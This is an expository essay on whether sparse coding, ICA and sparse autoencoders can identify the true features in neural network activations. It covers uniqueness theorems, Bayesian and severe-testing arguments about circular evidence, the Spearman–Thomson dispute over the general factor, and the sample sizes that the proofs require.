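# Conditional identifiability: can the sparse generative model behind recovered neural network features be supported without those features?

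## What do sparse coding and ICA recover, and what must they assume?

Sparse coding and independent component analysis (ICA) are statistical methods that try to recover separate signals from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from microphone recordings of several people talking in a room. Neuroscientists have used sparse coding to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. More recently, researchers have applied these methods to the numbers that pass between the layers of trained neural networks to study how the networks work.

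A single neuron in a neural network often responds in several unrelated contexts. One proposed explanation, which *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) summarises, is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. If so, reading neurons one at a time won't isolate the features, and researchers have to find the directions instead.

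Sparse coding and ICA return a set of directions for almost any data. Mathematicians have proved that these directions are correct for certain kinds of data. Their proofs rely on an assumption about how the data arose, and we can't check that assumption just by inspecting a trained network.

### Activations as mixtures

An activation is the vector of numbers that one layer of a network produces for one input, such as one token (a word or a piece of a word). Call it x and suppose it has n entries. Both methods rest on the model

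x = As

where A is a matrix with fixed columns a₁, …, aₘ and s is a list of m numbers that changes from input to input. Written out, x = s₁a₁ + … + sₘaₘ. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent component analysis*, call this a generative model, because it describes how the observed data come about. Only x is visible, and the analyst has to estimate both A and s. In ICA, A is the mixing matrix and the entries of s are the sources. In sparse coding, A is the dictionary and s is the code.

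Suppose a language model had one direction for French text and another for text inside quotation marks. The activation for a quoted French word might then be 2.1 times the French direction plus 0.8 times the quotation direction, with every other entry of the code at zero. This description assumes that each feature has a single fixed direction and that contributions add. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, lists this format as a requirement for recovery, prior to any assumption about sparsity.

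Doubling a column of A and halving its source leaves x unchanged, as does flipping the signs of both or reordering the columns and their sources together. These ambiguities are harmless, so "recovering the dictionary" always means recovering it up to order, sign and scale.

Given a dictionary D, sparse coding looks for the k-sparse code z (one with at most k non-zero entries) that brings Dz closest to x. When the dictionary is also unknown, most algorithms alternate between finding codes for many data points and improving the dictionary. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) note in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that finding the codes is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, and that classical dictionary learning does not scale to the millions or billions of tokens that interpretability work needs.

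The usual way round this is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one wide hidden layer. It replaces the search with a single trained function:

z = σ(W(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b′

Training adjusts W, D, b and b′. The function σ sets most entries to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. One common version minimises, on average over activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries, weighted by λ, so training pushes entries that contribute little to the reconstruction towards zero. The TopK version has no penalty. Instead, σ keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises only the reconstruction error. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the Pythia language models with 64 dictionary columns per activation dimension and 32 active units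 per token.

An SAE thus only approximates sparse coding, while the uniqueness theory applies to solutions of the sparse coding problem itself. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the SAE's nearly linear encoder is not expressive enough to find those solutions. Even if activations were perfect sparse mixtures, the uniqueness guarantee would apply to an SAE's dictionary only to the extent that the SAE came close to solving the problem.

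### Why covariance cannot choose the directions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions using the correlations between entries of x. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) presented ICA as an extension of PCA, which can impose independence only up to second order (variances and covariances) and therefore always returns orthogonal directions.

A short calculation shows where second-order information runs out. Take as many sources as dimensions, uncorrelated, each with mean zero and variance 1. Now whiten the data: subtract the mean and multiply by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, so that the result x′ has variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. The mixing matrix of the whitened data, A′, then satisfies A′A′ᵀ = I, which makes it a rotation, possibly with a reflection. But for any other rotation Q,

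x′ = A′s = (A′Qᵀ)(Qs)

and the rotated sources Qs also have variance 1 and no correlations. Every rotation fits the covariance equally well.

Whitening still helps because it reduces the number of unknowns from n² to n(n − 1)/2 (Forré, 2026, *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*). In two dimensions, it reduces four unknowns to one angle, and in 1,000 dimensions, it reduces 1,000,000 unknowns to 499,500.

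To see what could fix that angle, let s₁ and s₂ be independent Laplace variables, each with a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Look at the data along a direction at angle θ from the s₁ axis, so that y = s₁cos θ + s₂sin θ. The variance of y is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 whatever the angle. Excess kurtosis, which for a variable with mean zero and variance 1 is the average fourth power minus 3, does depend on the angle. For independent sources it obeys

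kurt(y) = cos⁴θ · kurt(s₁) + sin⁴θ · kurt(s₂)

A Laplace variable has excess kurtosis 3. At 45 degrees both weights equal ¼, and the total is 1.5.

| Angle from a source axis | Variance | Excess kurtosis, Laplace sources | Uniform sources | Gaussian sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 3 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 15° | 1 | 2.625 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 30° | 1 | 1.875 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 45° | 1 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 0 |

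For both Laplace and uniform sources, searching for the angle with the largest absolute kurtosis leads to the source axes. As the central limit theorem suggests, a sum of independent variables tends to be more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian directions are those that contain only one source.

The rotated coordinates also stop being independent. At 45 degrees they are u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. These are uncorrelated, but the average of u²v² is 2.5, whereas it would be 1 if they were independent. The average is higher because an extreme value of one source makes both u and v large.

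With Gaussian sources, the average of u²v² is exactly 1. The joint density of two independent Gaussians with variance 1 depends only on distance from the origin, so rotating the data doesn't change its distribution. No other statistic can therefore distinguish one rotation from another, even with more samples.

Kurtosis is a convenient gauge of non-Gaussianity, but it isn't conclusive. Forré gives the example of a variable that equals zero with probability 2/3 and ±a with probability 1/6 each, which has an excess kurtosis of exactly 0 but is not Gaussian. High kurtosis in the data also doesn't establish that there are independent sources underneath, since some heavy-tailed distributions are rotationally symmetric, like the isotropic Gaussian.

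### What ICA assumes

Comon's theorem generalizes the two-dimensional picture. In Forré's version, suppose the same n-dimensional data have two descriptions, x = As and x = Bt, up to constant shifts, where A and B are invertible. Suppose also that within each of s and t, the entries are mutually independent and none is constant, and that at most one entry of s is Gaussian. Then A and B have the same columns up to order and scale, and the entries of s and t match in the same way.

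The theorem doesn't assume a particular source distribution, and it doesn't require kurtosis to be nonzero or even to exist. It allows at most one Gaussian source, because with two, the rotation between them is again undetermined. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) weakens independence to pairwise mean independence, where knowing one source does not change the expected value of another. Non-Gaussian sources are then no longer enough for uniqueness, which also requires further conditions on the higher moments.

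*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) applies the ICA theorem to neural networks almost unchanged. If a network's embedding is an invertible linear mixture of independent concepts, at most one of them Gaussian, then any linear map that produces independent components recovers the concepts, up to order and scale.

For activations in superposition, though, A is overcomplete, meaning it has more columns than rows, and conventional ICA returns at most n directions. According to *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024), the data still determine the mixing matrix if no source is Gaussian and no two of its columns are parallel. But an overcomplete A has no inverse. Infinitely many lists s give the same x, so even knowing the dictionary exactly would not determine the code for a given activation.

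### What sparse coding assumes in its place

Sparsity can close that gap. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, consider data whose codes have at most k non-zero entries. If no two different k-sparse codes give the same data point (the spark condition), and the codes in the data set cover enough combinations of dictionary columns, then any other k-sparse coding of the data with the same number of columns uses the same dictionary, up to column order and scale.

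That list does not include independence. Hillar and Sommer construct the codes in their main theorem deterministically. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) also proves an identifiability result for SAE features without assuming any probabilistic structure on the coefficients. Other theorists assume both sparsity and independence. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for instance, assumes that the true features are sparse, independent and identically distributed.

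Sparsity and independence are separate properties, and each can hold without the other. They are easy to confuse when using the penalised loss. For a fixed dictionary, minimising squared error plus λ‖z‖₁ amounts to finding the most probable code when the noise is Gaussian and the code's entries are independent Laplace variables, so anyone who interprets the loss this way assumes both properties at once.

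Hyvärinen and Oja's first illustration of ICA uses independent sources that are not sparse. The two sources are uniform between −√3 and √3, so each is almost never zero. Mixing them along the directions (2, 2) and (3, 1) gives data that fill a parallelogram whose edges run along those directions. ICA can recover the directions.

Another of their examples shows sparsity without independence. A pair of numbers equals (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) or (−1, 0), with probability ¼ each, so exactly one entry is always non-zero. The entries are uncorrelated but not independent, since a non-zero value in one forces a zero in the other.

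Hyvärinen and Oja use this pair only to show that uncorrelated variables can be dependent. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the four points have coordinates (±1/√2, ±1/√2), with all four sign combinations equally likely, so the new coordinates are independent. The diagonal directions therefore meet the conditions of Comon's theorem. The original directions meet the sparse coding conditions with k = 1, because every point lies on one of the original axes. On the same data, ICA would return a dictionary rotated 45 degrees from the one sparse coding returns, and a valid uniqueness theorem would support each.

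Both theorems are correct. Each establishes uniqueness only among descriptions of one kind, and the four points have descriptions of both kinds. Real activations are far messier than four points in a plane, and I wouldn't expect them to satisfy either set of conditions so neatly. But the example shows that a dictionary can be the only one that fits an assumption without being the one that produced the data.

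### Existence, uniqueness and use

All these guarantees establish conditional identifiability, meaning that the output is the true dictionary if the model holds. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) gives a recent example for network activations. If a classifier is trained to its optimum on labels that depend on hidden variables through a log-linear model, and the layer is wide enough for the task, then the part of the activation that affects the classifier's output is a linear function of the hidden variables. If those variables are also k-sparse, with any distribution, and the mixing matrix satisfies the spark condition, each activation has exactly one k-sparse code. The paper proves that the mixing is linear, which most of the other results assume, but it still assumes sparsity.

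When the data do not come from the assumed generative model, an SAE can still return a reconstruction. ICA returns the directions along which the data look least Gaussian, known as projection pursuit directions, as Hyvärinen and Oja explain. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) starts from this situation and asks what an optimal dictionary looks like for data that no sparse process generated. For linear ICA, *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) calls the uniqueness claim vacuous when the data are not mixtures of independent components, because a decomposition into such components need not exist.

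Nelson and colleagues distinguish two senses of "identifiable". A model is statistically identifiable if independent fits to the same data distribution match each other, which anyone can check by training twice. It is structurally identifiable if the fit matches the variables that produced the data. They consider the structural sense impossible to evaluate without access to the true concepts, which nobody has for a trained language model.

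A report that somebody has "found the features" of a network can therefore mean any of the following:

- A sparse description exists: some dictionary with k-sparse codes reproduces the activations to within a stated error.
- The description is unique: no other dictionary does so under the same constraints, apart from changes of order, sign and scale.
- The network uses it: the network's later computation depends on the activation through those particular source values.

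The existence claim has content only if it limits k and the error and specifies the number of columns in the dictionary. If k can equal n, any n linearly independent columns reproduce every n-dimensional activation exactly. The uniqueness claim also depends on its constraints, as the four points showed. Comon's theorem and Hillar and Sommer's both assume that a suitable description exists and conclude that it is unique.

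Neither theorem shows whether the network uses the recovered sources. The next layer receives x, which is the same vector whether we write it as As or as (AQᵀ)(Qs), so the choice between them doesn't change what the network computes. A source could be real in the structural sense, having helped to produce the activation, while every later layer ignores it. SAEs can also find sparse descriptions where there is no learned computation to describe. For example, Heap and colleagues got broadly similar SAE quality scores from transformers with random weights and from trained ones. To support the claim of use, we have to find out what the later layers respond to, and the distribution of x alone does not contain that information.

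## Why are the recovered features weak evidence for the model that produced them?

An SAE trained on a language model returns thousands of directions, and someone who reads the passages on which one of them is active can often say what those passages have in common. It is tempting to take this as a sign that the activations really are sparse mixtures. In steps, the reasoning would be:

1. If the activations are sparse mixtures of fixed directions, the method recovers those directions.
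2. The method returned sparse codes and readable directions.
3. So the activations are sparse mixtures of fixed directions.
4. So, by step 1, the directions that the method returned are the true ones.

Few people would defend this reconstructed argument when it is written out. But anyone who treats readable features as evidence for the model, and later treats the model as evidence for the features, has gone through all four steps.

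Step 4 follows from steps 1 and 3, as long as the SAE comes close to solving the sparse coding problem. The argument fails at step 3. The theorem behind step 1 only describes what the method returns when the model is true. If the method returns much the same thing when the model is false, we can't tell from the output whether the model is true.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model's representations have an exact K-sparse description with M columns, and that the inputs produce a rich enough variety of combinations. They prove that no other well-behaved dictionary describes the same representations exactly with fewer than K active columns, and that any dictionary with fewer than M columns needs at least 2K active columns for some input. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove that such features exist, and write that one might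 even take so strong a conclusion as a reason to doubt the assumption.

### What the method would return anyway

A TopK SAE with k = 32 would give 32-sparse codes for language model activations, stock prices or random noise, so the sparsity of its codes is not evidence of where the data came from. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats recovering a particular hidden structure as a separate outcome from the reconstruction and sparsity that training rewards. Researchers can check recovery directly only on synthetic data generated from a known dictionary.

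The reconstruction error is more informative, because nothing in the method forces it to be small. Even so, a small error needn't mean that the data have sparse structure. Take points from a round two-dimensional Gaussian, which has no preferred directions at all, and a dictionary of m evenly spaced lines through the origin. Give each point a 1-sparse code, namely its projection onto the nearest line. The share of the variance that this leaves unexplained is

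½ − (m/2π) sin(π/m)

Two dictionary columns explain 82% of the variance, four explain 95% and eight explain 98.7%. Rotating the dictionary by any angle doesn't change these figures. High-dimensional space is much harder to cover with lines, so an equally small error on 1,000-dimensional activations would be more impressive. How much more depends on the error the same SAE achieves on data with the same covariance but no sparse structure.

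Recovered features can be readable, which is what people find persuasive about them, even if the assumed sources do not exist. Suppose a layer represents the time of year as a point on a circle, with December next to January. An SAE with twelve columns and one active unit could space its columns evenly around the circle. Each column would be active on text about one stretch of the year, so an interpreter would label them "March", "April" and so on. If the dates were spread evenly, these columns would explain nearly 98% of the variance, even though the layer would hold one continuous two-dimensional variable and no monthly sources.

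*Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (2025) proposes a model of data in which features normally have more than one dimension. In this model, a typical component feature maps out a treelike region with four-dimensional geometry, so a single direction can't represent it. The paper suggests that researchers might find such features by clustering the columns of a trained SAE. If its model were right, we should expect an SAE to return many directions that look meaningful individually. Heap and colleagues got broadly similar SAE scores from random and trained transformers, which is another reason to expect meaningful-looking features even from data that don't fit the sparse generative model.

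The method can also recover features poorly when the model is true. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* includes an example, built from known features, in which two features have true values of 1.0 and 0.8 and the SAE returns 0.2 and 0. So a missing feature isn't strong evidence against the model either.

### Independent evidence as a likelihood ratio

To put a number on "weak", let M be the hypothesis that the activations come from the sparse generative model, and let E be an observation. Bayes' theorem says that

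P(M | E) / P(not-M | E) = [P(E | M) / P(E | not-M)] × P(M) / P(not-M)

The quantity in square brackets is the likelihood ratio, also called the Bayes factor. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, explains the Bayes factor as the factor by which one could revise the prior odds.

E is independent evidence about M to the extent that this ratio differs from 1. ("Independent" here is unrelated to the independent sources of ICA.) If the method guarantees E, both probabilities equal 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. For example, a TopK SAE guarantees sparse codes.

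For readable features the ratio is probably somewhat above 1. Suppose, for illustration, that an SAE would return them with probability 0.95 if the model were true and 0.90 if it were false. The ratio is then about 1.06, which raises a prior of 0.50 to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 0.51. The table varies the second probability and keeps the prior at 0.50.

| Chance of readable features if M is true | If M is false | Likelihood ratio | P(M) after readable features | P(M) after unreadable features |
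|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

In the top row, failing the test would have changed the probability much more than passing it did, as is generally true of tests that nearly everything passes.

Having many readable features doesn't strengthen the evidence for M much. If each were independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, a hundred of them would multiply the odds by more than 200. But multiplying the ratios is valid only if one feature's readability has no bearing on another's, both if M is true and if M is false. All hundred came from the same SAE, text and readers, so whatever made the first fifty readable probably made the others readable too.

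The chance of E when M is false is the hard number to estimate, because "not-M" covers every other way the activations could have arisen. It is the average of the chance of E under each rival hypothesis, weighted by how plausible each hypothesis is.

A similar average applies to a hypothesis with adjustable parts. Rosenkrantz's *Why Glymour Is a Bayesian* illustrates this with an example from astronomy. Ptolemy's theory puts the centre of Venus's epicycle (the smaller circle on which the planet travels) somewhere on the line through the Earth and the Sun. The Copernican theory in effect puts it at the Sun. Rosenkrantz divides the line into three qualitative arrangements, only one of which fits the phases of Venus that astronomers saw through telescopes. The Copernican theory therefore has a likelihood of 1 and the Ptolemaic theory has an average likelihood of 1/3, so the observation favours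 Copernicus by 3 to 1.

The bare claim that a sparse description exists doesn't specify k, the number of columns or the error. Like Ptolemaic astronomy, it can be adjusted to fit very different data, so its fit to the activations we have is only weak evidence for it.

### Using a hypothesis to test itself

Defenders of sparse features can reasonably answer the charge of circularity by pointing out that scientists constantly use a theory to interpret the measurements that test it, and that it would be absurd to reject all of those tests. The philosopher Clark Glymour based an account of confirmation on this practice, which he called bootstrapping, in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). He argued that a hypothesis may be used to compute the quantities that test it, provided that the computation does not guarantee a favourable instance regardless of the data.

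Rosenkrantz goes through Glymour's main example. Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers both held that planets further from the centre of motion take longer to go round. In the Copernican theory, observed positions determine the relative sizes of the orbits. Venus moves further from the Sun in the sky than Mercury does, so its orbit must enclose Mercury's, and its period should be longer. The periods come from separate observations, which could have contradicted this prediction but confirmed it.

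Ptolemaic astronomers had no comparable way to work out the sizes of the orbits. They ordered the planets by assuming the relation between distance and period, so no observation of the planets could count for or against that relation within their theory.

A TopK SAE imposes sparsity, as the Ptolemaic astronomers imposed this relation. But other tests on recovered directions can resemble the Copernican one, because the data can contradict an assumption even if the analyst used it to find the directions. For example, an analyst who assumes independent sources might whiten two-dimensional data and choose the axes that maximise kurtosis, as ICA might. If the coordinates u and v along those axes were independent, the average of u²v² would be 1. But if the data come from a round Gaussian whose variance is 0.5 for half of the points and 1.5 for the rest, excess kurtosis is 0.75 in every direction.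 The search will then return an arbitrary pair of axes, and the average of u²v² will be 1.25 whichever pair it returns, which contradicts independence.

Rosenkrantz argues that Glymour's condition is a piece of ordinary probability. Write T for the background theory. Then e supports h if

P(e | T) < P(e | h, T)

The left-hand side is a weighted average of the chance of e with h and the chance of e without it. It is smaller than the right-hand side only if e is less probable without h, so the inequality holds exactly when the likelihood ratio is above 1.

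Christensen showed in *Glymour on evidential relevance* that Glymour's original account lets clearly irrelevant evidence confirm a hypothesis, and *Revisions of Bootstrap Testing* accepts that his counterexamples defeat the formal version. Glymour had also allowed a hypothesis to be assumed in its own test, later called "macho-bootstrapping". Douven and Meijs (2006) note in *Bootstrap Confirmation Made Quantitative* that he gave this up under criticism and allowed only other hypotheses as assumptions.

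The restricted rule would stop a researcher from using sparsity to find a dictionary and then citing the sparsity of its codes as evidence. It would still let the researcher use that dictionary to test something that the training didn't impose, such as whether the activation for a quoted French word is close to the sum of the French and quotation contributions. The rule would also exclude the ICA calculation above, in which independence is both assumed and tested. That seems too strict, because the calculation could clearly have counted against independence. The comparison of probabilities handles both cases correctly.

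### Severe tests

Mayo requires more than a favourable ratio. In her view, data warrant a hypothesis only if they agree with it and the hypothesis would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false. Readable features agree with the model. But with the illustrative numbers, they would appear 90% of the time even if the model were false, so they are weak evidence for it.

Part of her complaint about Bayes factors concerns selection. Suppose a researcher tries 20 combinations of layer, dictionary size and k, and reports the one that worked best. If each attempt had a 10% chance of passing with a false model, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 88%. A Bayes factor computed from the reported run alone ignores the other 19. A Bayesian can correct this by describing the evidence in full ("the best of 20 attempts passed"), which changes its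 probability under both hypotheses. To do so, they need to know how many attempts there were.

She also objects to comparing hypotheses that don't exhaust the possibilities. In an example she takes from the Bayesians she is criticising, one white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so supports "90% of swans are white" over it by an infinite factor. But seeing one white swan does almost nothing to rule out 30% or 60%. Similarly, showing that a sparse model beats PCA or a dictionary of random directions may rule out only those alternatives.

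Mayo's requirement is more useful as a question about a test than as a score. She and Spanos also proposed a numerical measure of severity, but Glymour's *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows a problem with it. In a one-sided test of a mean, if the claim is that the mean exceeds some value and it actually equals that value, the score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a fixed pass mark of 0.95 would accept the false claim 5% of the time, however large the sample.

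Between them, Glymour's condition and Mayo's suggest four things to ask of any proposed evidence for the generative model:

- What result would have counted against the model, and could this method have returned it?
- How probable is the actual result under the most plausible rivals, including continuous and multidimensional features, and not merely under the easiest one to beat?
- Which assumptions of the model did the researchers use to obtain the result, and is the thing they tested different from what those assumptions impose?
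- How many settings, measures and examples did they try, and did they choose the pass mark beforehand?

Peng and colleagues' experiments could have produced results contrary to their theory. The theory implies that a broad feature replaced by narrower ones as the dictionary grows should return when the dictionary grows further. The usual view was that SAE features just keep splitting. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 columns on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and looked at hierarchies of prefixes, places and species. Recovery was best at every level of each hierarchy with 65,000 or 131,000 columns, and in some cases the broad feature faded and then returned.

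These results are weaker evidence against rival explanations. A bigger dictionary has more columns that might match any given label by chance, so recovery could improve with size even if no atomic features existed. It is harder to explain the dip and return in recovery this way. SAEs trained on different data were also found to share far more directions than PCA does, but PCA is an easy baseline to beat.

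### Spearman, Thomson and the general factor

Psychologists long disputed an inference of this kind. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests form a hierarchy. When the tests are suitably ordered in a table, the correlations fall steadily along each row and down each column, and the columns are roughly proportional to one another. He took this pattern as a sign of a single general ability, g, which contributes to every test alongside abilities specific to each one.

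If he was right, the correlation between tests i and j is gᵢgⱼ, where gᵢ is the correlation of test i with the general ability. For any four tests a, b, c and d it follows that

r_ac · r_bd − r_ad · r_bc = 0

because both products equal g_a g_b g_c g_d. This is the tetrad condition. Four tests give three such products (pairing a with b, with c or with d), and all three should be equal. Spearman treated near-zero differences throughout a table of correlations as a test for the general factor.

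In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) used dice to show that causes can produce the hierarchy of correlations Spearman's theory predicts even when none of them is common to every test. Each die stands for a cause, and a person's score on a test is the total of the dice assigned to it. Two tests that share dice will correlate, and the correlation equals the number of shared dice divided by the square root of the product of the two tests' dice counts. To imitate Spearman's theory, Thomson put the same 19 dice into all ten tests and added different numbers of extra dice to each. His rival model had no dice common to all the tests. It used 36 dice that each entered two to five tests, mostly two to four, and 109 that each entered only one.

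These are the correlations for his first four tests in each arrangement, with the tetrad products worked out underneath:

| | One general factor | Overlapping causes, no general factor |
|---|---|---|
| r_ab | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| r_ac | 0.729 | 0.730 |
| r_ad | 0.601 | 0.593 |
| r_bc | 0.665 | 0.650 |
| r_bd | 0.548 | 0.550 |
| r_cd | 0.461 | 0.500 |
| r_ab · r_cd | 0.400 | 0.434 |
| r_ac · r_bd | 0.400 | 0.402 |
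| r_ad · r_bc | 0.400 | 0.386 |

The right-hand column satisfies the tetrad condition only approximately, with products that differ by less than 0.05. Over all ten tests, the two sets of correlations differ by 0.016 on average, and Thomson calculated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand subjects to measure correlations that precisely. He and his students threw 5,220 dice, enough for ten tests on 36 imaginary boys, and he applied Spearman's criterion to the totals. The result was 1.04, or 1.01 on a stricter version, close to the value of 1 that a general factor should give.

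Spearman had considered other causes. He had argued that if tests shared abilities only within groups, the high correlations would cluster within those groups and the hierarchy would vanish. But he had tacitly assumed that the groups don't overlap. He had therefore judged the pattern improbable without a general factor after considering only one rival explanation, and another that he hadn't considered made the pattern probable.

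Thomson said that the mathematics left the existence of general ability an open question, and that it would be illogical to call it a fiction. He also conceded that his arrangement of dice wasn't random, which matters for the likelihood ratio because a rival model that someone has to arrange by hand should get little weight in the average.

His later "sampling theory" removed much of that weakness. It assumes that the mind contains a very large number of small causes, or "bonds", and that each test draws on a random selection of them. If four tests draw on 81%, 64%, 49% and 36% of the bonds, the expected correlation between any two is the square root of the product of their fractions. For the first two tests, this is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. All three tetrad products then equal 0.3024, so the condition holds exactly in expectation without anyone arranging the overlaps.

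Tredoux (2025) defends Spearman against this version in *A Gaggle of g's*. He argues that a stock of bonds that can contribute to every test is already a general ability cut into pieces, and that the fractions are Spearman's gᵢ (squared, in this example) under another name. The algebra supports his claim about the fractions, but it also means that the correlations can't show whether there is one underlying ability or thousands of small causes. Thomson thought this mattered for how psychologists talked about their results, and his *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (1951) included a section on the danger of "reifying" factors, or treating a calculated quantity as a thing.

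In 1916 Thomson acknowledged that non-mathematical reasons might settle the matter. According to Tredoux, Hans Eysenck later turned to such reasons and judged the sampling theory unlikely, based on reaction times and other results from elementary cognitive tasks. Arthur Jensen considered the theory too vague to falsify directly. Others have since revived it as a possible account of how the mind works.

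## Can a good sparse fit prove its own uniqueness?

Spearman couldn't rule out Thomson's overlapping causes, because both explanations fitted his correlations. For some data sets, however, we can prove that only one dictionary of a given size fits at a given level of sparsity, without assuming anything about how the data arose.

The best mathematical answer to the charge of circularity is to defend the features without assuming that sparse sources generated the data. A defender can show that a sparse description exists by producing one. If its dictionary and codes pass certain checks, a theorem guarantees that no other description of the same kind fits the data.

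### From planes to columns

The central check is the spark condition, which requires every set of 2k columns to be linearly independent. Different k-sparse codes always give different data points exactly when this holds, because the difference between two such codes has at most 2k non-zero entries. Three directions in one plane violate the condition for k = 2, since any two of them can produce every point in the plane.

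Hillar and Sommer begin with the case k = 1. Suppose that A has m columns, no two of them parallel and none zero, and that the data set contains one point on each column's line. For simplicity, let these points be the columns themselves, a₁, …, aₘ. Now suppose that someone describes the same points with a different dictionary B, which also has m columns and uses one of them per point. Then

aᵢ = cᵢ b_π(i)

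where π(i) is the number of the column of B that point i uses. No cᵢ can be zero, because aᵢ isn't. Nor can two points use the same column of B, because both would then be multiples of it and so parallel to each other. The m points therefore use m different columns, which is all that B has. Every column of B is a rescaled column of A, and the two dictionaries are the same up to order, sign and scale.

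This proof assumes nothing about the rival dictionary B except its size. The most general earlier result required B to satisfy the spark condition too. Dropping that requirement matters for certifying a fit, because nobody can check whether an undiscovered rival satisfies it.

With k = 2, each point lies in the plane of some two columns, so a single point no longer determines a column. Suppose A has three linearly independent columns in three-dimensional space. The data then lie in three planes through the origin, one for each pair of columns. Suppose each plane contains four data points, no two of them in line with the origin. A rival dictionary with three columns has at most three planes, so by the pigeonhole principle, at least two of the four points in each original plane must lie in the same rival plane. Those two points and the origin determine a plane, so the rival plane is the original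 one. Each column of A lies where two of the planes meet, so the rival's columns must lie along the same lines.

For larger k, Hillar and Sommer use the pigeonhole principle to match k-dimensional subspaces, then intersect these to match (k − 1)-dimensional ones, and continue down to single columns. Once the dictionaries match, the spark condition forces the codes to match too.

### How much error the proof allows

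No SAE reproduces language model activations exactly. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the theorem to fits with errors. Suppose a dictionary reproduces every data point to within a distance η. If η is below a limit that depends on the dictionary and the codes, every other dictionary of the same size that also fits the data to within η has nearly the same columns, with differences at most proportional to η.

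For k = 1 and columns of length 1, the condition works out as

η < ½ c sin(θ/2)

where θ is the smallest angle between the lines of any two columns, and c is the smallest coefficient among the m points (one per column) that the proof uses. With a larger tolerance, a rival might run one column between two neighbouring ones and use it for both.

The misleading fits to round data in the previous section exceed this limit. For points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, eight evenly spaced lines again explain 98.7% of the variance. Neighbouring lines are 22.5 degrees apart, so the theorem requires every error to be below ½ sin 11.25°, or about 0.098. Points midway between two lines have an error of 0.195, so the fit fails the check. It should fail, because the same eight lines rotated by any angle fit equally well.

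Garfinkle and Hillar point out that an analyst with a proposed solution can compute whether it meets their conditions for uniqueness, because those conditions concern only the dictionary, the codes and the error. In this sense, a fit can be enough to prove its own uniqueness.

However, deciding whether a dictionary satisfies the spark condition is NP-hard, and with 4,096 columns and k = 40 there are about 6 × 10¹⁶⁹ sets of 80 columns to check. Garfinkle and Hillar need fewer of these sets if only the dictionary has to be unique, but computing the constant that limits η still takes exponential time in general.

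Almost every dictionary satisfies the exact spark condition when the data have at least 2k dimensions, as activations with 768 dimensions do for k = 40. For a fit with errors, what matters is the margin by which the columns are independent. Garfinkle and Hillar mention mutual coherence, the largest inner product (ignoring sign) between two columns of length 1, as a quick way to bound that margin. A coherence below 1/(2k − 1), which is 0.0127 for k = 40, guarantees the spark condition. But no arrangement of 4,096 columns in 768 dimensions has a coherence that low, because the root-mean-square inner product between different columns is always at least 0.0325, and the coherence can't be lower than that.

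### How much data the proof needs

Garfinkle and Hillar's sufficient sample size comes from arranging the m columns in a ring and using the m runs of k neighbouring columns as supports. Each support needs (k − 1)C(m, k) + 1 data points, where C(m, k) is the number of ways of choosing k columns from m. In total this makes

N = m(k − 1)C(m, k) + m

For three columns and k = 2, N is 12, or four points in each of three planes. The table compares this formula with two from Hillar and Sommer, who assume error-free data.

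| Guarantee | Formula | m = 3, k = 2 | m = 64, k = 8 | m = 4,096, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer: one set of codes that works for every dictionary satisfying the spark condition | k · C(m, k)² | 18 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ |
| Hillar and Sommer: k + 1 random codes on every support, for one given dictionary | (k + 1) · C(m, k) | 9 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁹⁸ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar: data with errors | m(k − 1) · C(m, k) + m | 12 | 2 × 10¹² | 5 × 10¹⁰¹ |

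The right-hand column matches the settings Nelson and colleagues used for activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. They trained on 512 million tokens. The theorem requires roughly 10⁹³ times as many.

These sample sizes are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. The formula includes C(m, k) because the pigeonhole argument has to work even for a rival that spreads the points of one subspace as evenly as possible over all of its 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports. A rival found by training is unlikely to do this. Hillar and Sommer report computer experiments in which dictionary learning seemed to succeed with less data than their formulas require. Garfinkle and Hillar simulated small cases and found that the pigeonhole step almost always worked once the sample passed a small fraction of the size that guarantees it.

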